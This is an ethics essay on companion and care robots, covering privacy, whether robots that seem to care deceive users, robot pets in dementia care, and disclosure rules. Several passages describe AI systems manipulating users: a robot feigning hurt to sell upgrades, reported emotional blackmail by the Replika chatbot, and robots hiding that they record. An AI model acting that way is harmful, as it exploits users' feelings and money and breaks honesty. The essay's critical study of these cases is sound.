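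Coggins cites a 2006 *Washington Post* report about Kismet, an MIT robot whose face imitated human expressions. Graduate students who worked near it late at night hung a curtain between themselves and the robot because its gaze distracted them and meeting its eye would prompt it to start interacting with them. Coggins also cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who found that people may put the imagined needs of an infant-like robot before their own and find it hard to leave it alone.

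Coggins argues that people respond to a robot of this kind as if somebody were there. This is a reply to the objection that the students lost their concentration, not their privacy, since a ringing telephone also interrupts people and few would say that it invades their privacy. The Kismet story is only an anecdote, but it fits Coggins's view, because people do not usually hang curtains to hide from a telephone. Limiting how long data is stored and who may see it does not prevent the harm, whether or not that harm counts as a loss of privacy.

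The objection is stronger against Sorell and Draper's later view of privacy, as control over access to information, than against their first, as being unobserved. An older woman who wants to find out whether she can climb out of the bath without the handrail may not want to try it in front of a robot, even one that stores nothing. But the intrusion Coggins describes is close to what Sorell and Draper call "presence", which they count as a benefit. The ACCOMPANY robot was supposed to move around with its user, stay nearby when the user watched television, and appear interested. An isolated person who welcomes this in the evening may still resent it in the bathroom.

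The woman in the bath needs to be able to send the robot out of the room until she calls it back; pausing the recording would not help her. She also has to feel free to send it out, and part of the ACCOMPANY design made that harder. The project's partners in Siena gave the robot a face on its tablet that could show "worry" or "displeasure", partly to remind users to treat it with consideration. The more effective the face is, the harder users will find it to send the robot away.

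## Does a robot that seems to care deceive its user?

Sorell and Draper, who base their account of deception on intention, think a robot that seems to care usually doesn't deceive its user, while Sharkey and Sharkey, who base theirs on effect, think it often does. The two pairs also disagree about which false beliefs count as deception.

### The argument about Paro

Paro is a furry robot seal that its makers designed for therapy with older people. It moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes when someone strokes it, and it reacts to voices and to being hit. As Sharkey and Sharkey report it, Sorell and Draper's argument runs:

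1. Deception is "the intentional creation of false beliefs".
2. With a lifelike robot, the false belief that counts is that it is a real person or animal.
3. Paro can comfort people without anyone intentionally making them believe that it is a real seal.
4. So using Paro deceives nobody.

Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, also attribute the second premise to Sorell and Draper.

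The conclusion goes further than the premises. If Paro can comfort people who know what it is, the therapy doesn't need deception, but a carer could still tell a resident that the seal is alive. The argument has to assume that nobody does this. That assumption is safe when the user knows Paro is a machine and doesn't imagine that it is fond of her, and neither side would call her deceived. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that people can enjoy an illusion they see through, as the audience does at a magic show.

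In 2014 Sorell and Draper did not answer the charge of deception directly. They listed it last among seven concerns from a review by Vallor, and concentrated on the one about users' freedom and autonomy. But their idea of "presence" already contained the third premise, since they thought that even a cuddly toy could have presence. They were less careful about the ACCOMPANY robot's face. They wrote that its expressions of emotion "aspire to make the relationship with the older person mutual". A relationship in which only one party has feelings isn't mutual, so a user who took those expressions as signs of feeling would be wrong about the robot. Sorell and Draper put the robot's "worry" and "displeasure" in quotation marks for their readers, but a user looking at its face gets no similar warning.

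According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper also claim that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone into serving the deceiver's interests. This seems too narrow. A son might set up his father's robot to say that the tobacconist is closed, in order to protect his father's health. The son gains nothing, but the lie takes a decision away from a competent adult, which the ACCOMPANY framework was meant to prevent. Either Sorell and Draper meant something broader, or their claim needs an exception for lies that override autonomy.

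### Deception without a deceiver

Sharkey and Sharkey dispute the first premise by focusing on the deceived instead of the deceiver. They follow the philosopher Sissela Bok, who holds that a person who passes on a falsehood in good faith is not lying, although the listener may still be deceived. They also note that birds avoid the viceroy butterfly, which is good to eat, because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. In another of their examples, some people with dementia believe that a children's doll is a real baby and try to feed it or give up their own bed for it.

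The butterfly example supports the Sharkeys' view less than it seems to. The butterfly's markings evolved because they fool birds, so they have a deceptive function even though nobody designed them. A defender of Sorell and Draper could widen the first premise to include such functions and still deny that every false impression is a deception. The doll is a better example because its function does not include fooling adults. But the defender could reply that the person who feeds it is mistaken rather than deceived, like someone who takes a coat on a door for an intruder. An effect-based account therefore needs a way to distinguish deception from ordinary error. The Sharkeys' best answer is that the illusion is produced by the robot's appearance and programmed behaviour, which people chose.

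In a 2015 paper that the Sharkeys discuss, Matthias takes a position between the two accounts. He argues that deception is necessarily involved when a machine says "I love you", because the machine has no such feeling, but that the deception may be "foreseen but not intended". The maker of a robot pet may want only to amuse children, yet be able to predict that some will mistake it for a live animal. The Sharkeys conclude that developers and sellers share responsibility for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen.

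Sorell and Draper could agree that such a maker is at fault and call the fault carelessness. The dispute would then be partly about which word to use, but the choice matters because Principle 4 prohibits designing robots "in a deceptive way" and doesn't mention careless design. Their reply is also weaker once a product is on sale. A company may learn that its customers believe the robot loves them, and keep the phrase because that belief keeps them attached. The company is then relying on the false belief, which is very close to intending it.

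### Knowing that it is a machine and thinking that it cares

The second premise is more open to objection. As Sharkey and Sharkey point out, people rarely mistake a robot for a real human or animal, so by Sorell and Draper's test, robots would seldom deceive anyone. But the Sharkeys worry that users will believe the robot has feelings, or understands or cares about them, and someone can believe this while knowing that it is a machine. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, mention an earlier study in which some participants saw Paro as having agency although they knew it was a robot.

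An intention-based account of deception can cover robots that seem to care if it counts false beliefs about a robot's feelings as well as false beliefs about whether it is alive. A designer who makes a robot say "I care about you", hoping that the user will believe it, would then be deceiving the user, but one who expected the user to take it as a pleasantry would not. The Sharkeys would call both cases deception if the user believed the robot.

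Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, doubts that such a belief need be false. He distinguishes three things a robot can mislead people about:

- the outside world, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment (external state deception);
- a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks (superficial state deception);
- a capacity that the robot has and conceals (hidden state deception).

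Danaher argues that what people call superficial state deception is usually not deception. We can't inspect other people's feelings, so we judge them by behaviour, and he thinks we should apply the same standard to robots. If a robot behaves consistently and completely as if it cared, the user is justified in treating the care as genuine. He says this is a claim about evidence, not about what feelings are. Sherry Turkle, whom he opposes, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

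Danaher's standard is harder to meet than it first appears. A robot fails it if it says "I care about you" but goes on playing music while its owner lies on the floor, because its behaviour is inconsistent. He also doesn't fully deal with a difference between robots and people. He argues that the lack of a biological brain should not outweigh good behavioural evidence. But the engineers of a simple robot may know that "I care about you" is a recording that plays at bedtime, which explains the behaviour without any caring. The user usually doesn't know this and would probably think it relevant.

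Later work mostly sides with the Sharkeys on what counts as deception. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treats a system that pretends to care as deceptive, and therefore a problem unless the benefits are large enough (*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also observes that most care robots merely automate tasks). Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, grade machines by what they claim about themselves:

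| Level | What the machine claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| 1 | Humanlike features, but openly a machine | "I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Goals of its own, with no reminder that it is a machine | "I believe in you! Keep going!" |
| 3 | Feelings or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die" |

"I care about you" belongs at level 3, which Babel and colleagues would permit only in rare cases such as preventing a suicide. They don't resolve the dispute over whether deception must be intentional, because they define deception as a deliberate act but also apply the word to humanlike design that misleads people unintentionally.

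There is little evidence about what users believe. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two retirement villages, who had eight sessions with a Pepper robot over four weeks. Ten met both a version that displayed emotions and one that did not, while a control group of four met only the unemotional version. The displays did not appear to affect how people accepted or perceived the robot, or how attached they became. This is mildly reassuring about harm, but van Maris and colleagues measured deception only indirectly, through those same attitudes, so a participant could have believed that Pepper was really happy and scored no differently.

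Bradwell and colleagues surveyed 67 possible buyers, visitors to a science gallery who had just handled robot pets and whose average age was 28. When asked an open question about ethical concerns, 40 had none and only four mentioned deception. When they rated a list of concerns from 1 to 7, deception averaged 3.44, compared with 4.72 for unequal access for people with less money. So worries about deception may not stop many people from buying a robot for a relative, but the survey doesn't show whether the relative will be deceived.

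### Robot pets in dementia care

The third premise, that Paro comforts people without their believing anything false, is weakest for users with dementia. In *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues studied robot cats and dogs in Swedish nursing homes, where residents often took them for real animals. Between 2022 and 2024 they conducted 93 interviews at 13 homes, mainly with nursing assistants, and about two-thirds touched on robots. They also visited eight homes for one to five days each.

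Swedish guidelines are strict about truthfully describing what a robot can do, but only a few of the care workers consistently did so. Residents forgot the explanation, and one assistant nurse said staff might have to introduce the same cat several times a day. Another called repeated explanation "cruel" and compared it to sitting in the cinema beside someone who insists on explaining the special effects.

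Many workers preferred to stay vague and follow the resident's lead. When one woman's robot dog was dirty or broken, staff replaced it with an identical one without telling her. Others actively kept up the illusion by asking whether the resident had fed the dog, bringing bowls and leashes, or gently tossing a robot cat into someone's lap so that it seemed to want company. Redmalm and colleagues found no clear boundary between playing along and lying.

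Some of this is deception by Sorell and Draper's own intention-based definition. The staff know that the cat is a machine, and they intend the resident to go on believing that it is alive. The maker may not have intended this, so the care worker is responsible on this account. An advantage of the account is that it distinguishes a worker who throws the cat into a resident's lap from one who explains that it is a machine and then sees the resident forget. Both residents may be equally deceived on the effect-based account.

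One resident had a robot cat that staff had permanently switched off. She praised it for being so calm, and kept water and cat food for it in her room. Programmed behaviour can hardly have deceived her, since the cat showed none. Her case is like that of the doll, and "mistaken" describes her at least as well as "deceived".

The staff mostly lie to comfort residents, so their lies would not be wrong under Sorell and Draper's reported test, except perhaps when a lie mainly saves the staff time. The Sharkeys would weigh the comfort against the possible harm. They accept that robot pets can improve vulnerable people's well-being, but fear that residents might neglect other people for the robot, or that relatives might visit less because the robot seems to meet the need for company. Both harms are predictions, and Redmalm and colleagues did not measure either.

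Neither test quite explains an incident that one assistant nurse had heard about from a colleague. Staff handed a resident a robot cat as if it were alive. The resident noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet, then realised what it was and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The resident was upset, which is a harm, but was complaining about the trick itself, and that complaint would have been fair even if the trick had not been upsetting.

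Redmalm and colleagues interviewed staff, not residents, so they had to infer what residents believed from the residents' behaviour and staff accounts. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia and social robots. They could not establish which features of a robot cause deception, partly, they say, because existing definitions make it difficult to tell when deception has occurred.

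### Affection that sells and eyes that mislead

Suppose a companion robot looks hurt when its owner declines to buy an upgrade, because the company has found that this increases sales. The owner knows that it is a robot but thinks that refusing will make it sad. This is manipulation for the company's benefit, which is what Sorell and Draper say makes deception wrong. Yet on their second premise it isn't deception, since the owner has not mistaken the robot for a person or an animal. They could still condemn it as exploitation, but a definition of deception that leaves out this case is too narrow. The premise should be dropped, since the intention-based account doesn't need it.

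Babel and colleagues cite reports that Replika, a companion chatbot, used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and pressed them to pay for upgrades. Replika has no body, but a robot could use the same methods. On the effect-based account, the robot's owner is deceived, and the wrong lies in the money they lose and the distress they suffer. That account explains less when an owner sees through the act and buys nothing. This owner has formed no false belief and perhaps suffered no harm, but the company still tried to deceive them, and explaining why the attempt was wrong requires referring to the company's intention.

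A robot can also mislead people about what it senses. Danaher discusses a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. He calls this kind of deception betrayal and considers it the most worrying of his three kinds. Members of the public may agree. In a study summarised in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, participants disapproved most of hidden deceptions, such as a cleaning robot secretly filming.

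Schafer and Edwards would amend Principle 4 to cover such cases. They argue that people protect their privacy by judging what others can see and hear, and that robots with human-looking eyes lead them to judge wrongly. A robot may have two eyes facing forward but sense infrared in every direction, so stepping behind it doesn't hide anyone. Designers should avoid such features or show in some other way what the robot can detect. Schafer and Edwards admit that their claim about how people read robot eyes needs more evidence. For their purposes they treat deliberate and accidental misdirection alike, which seems right here because a person who undresses behind the robot loses the same privacy either way. People who aren't frail or confused can make this mistake too, so a rule limited to "vulnerable users" would miss most of the people it affects.

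### Telling users what the robot is

In *Vulnerable users*, a reply to Principle 4 in the same journal issue as Sorell and Draper's paper, Collins (2017) argues that the principle is fundamentally flawed because it does not define "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". The lack of a definition for "machine nature" causes the most trouble for a duty of disclosure. The term might mean that a robot is not alive, that it has no feelings, or that it sends recordings to a company, and users who are told one of these things are not thereby told the others.

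The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this duty applies. A companion robot that runs on AI can fall under the duty, but the duty does not require users to be told that the robot has no feelings. If the robot is obviously a machine, the exception may mean that its maker need not tell the user anything.

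A stricter rule, suggested by the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, might require the robot to keep reminding its user that it is a machine without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and think it might spoil the comfort of a robot pet. In the Swedish homes, reminders distressed some residents, and others forgot them. The objection is weaker for users with mental capacity, since they can remember what they have heard and decide what to make of it. Babel and colleagues think openness should be standard in most applications, though they acknowledge doubts about whether a robot can work as a companion if it keeps denying that it has any agency.

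The Sharkeys would instead require a company that wanted to sell a robot for the care of vulnerable older people to first produce convincing evidence that it benefits them, much as a drug company must. They also propose a law against robots that pose as friends and sell things using what people tell them. Sorell and Draper could support that law without changing their definition of deception, because it targets the self-serving manipulation they already condemn.
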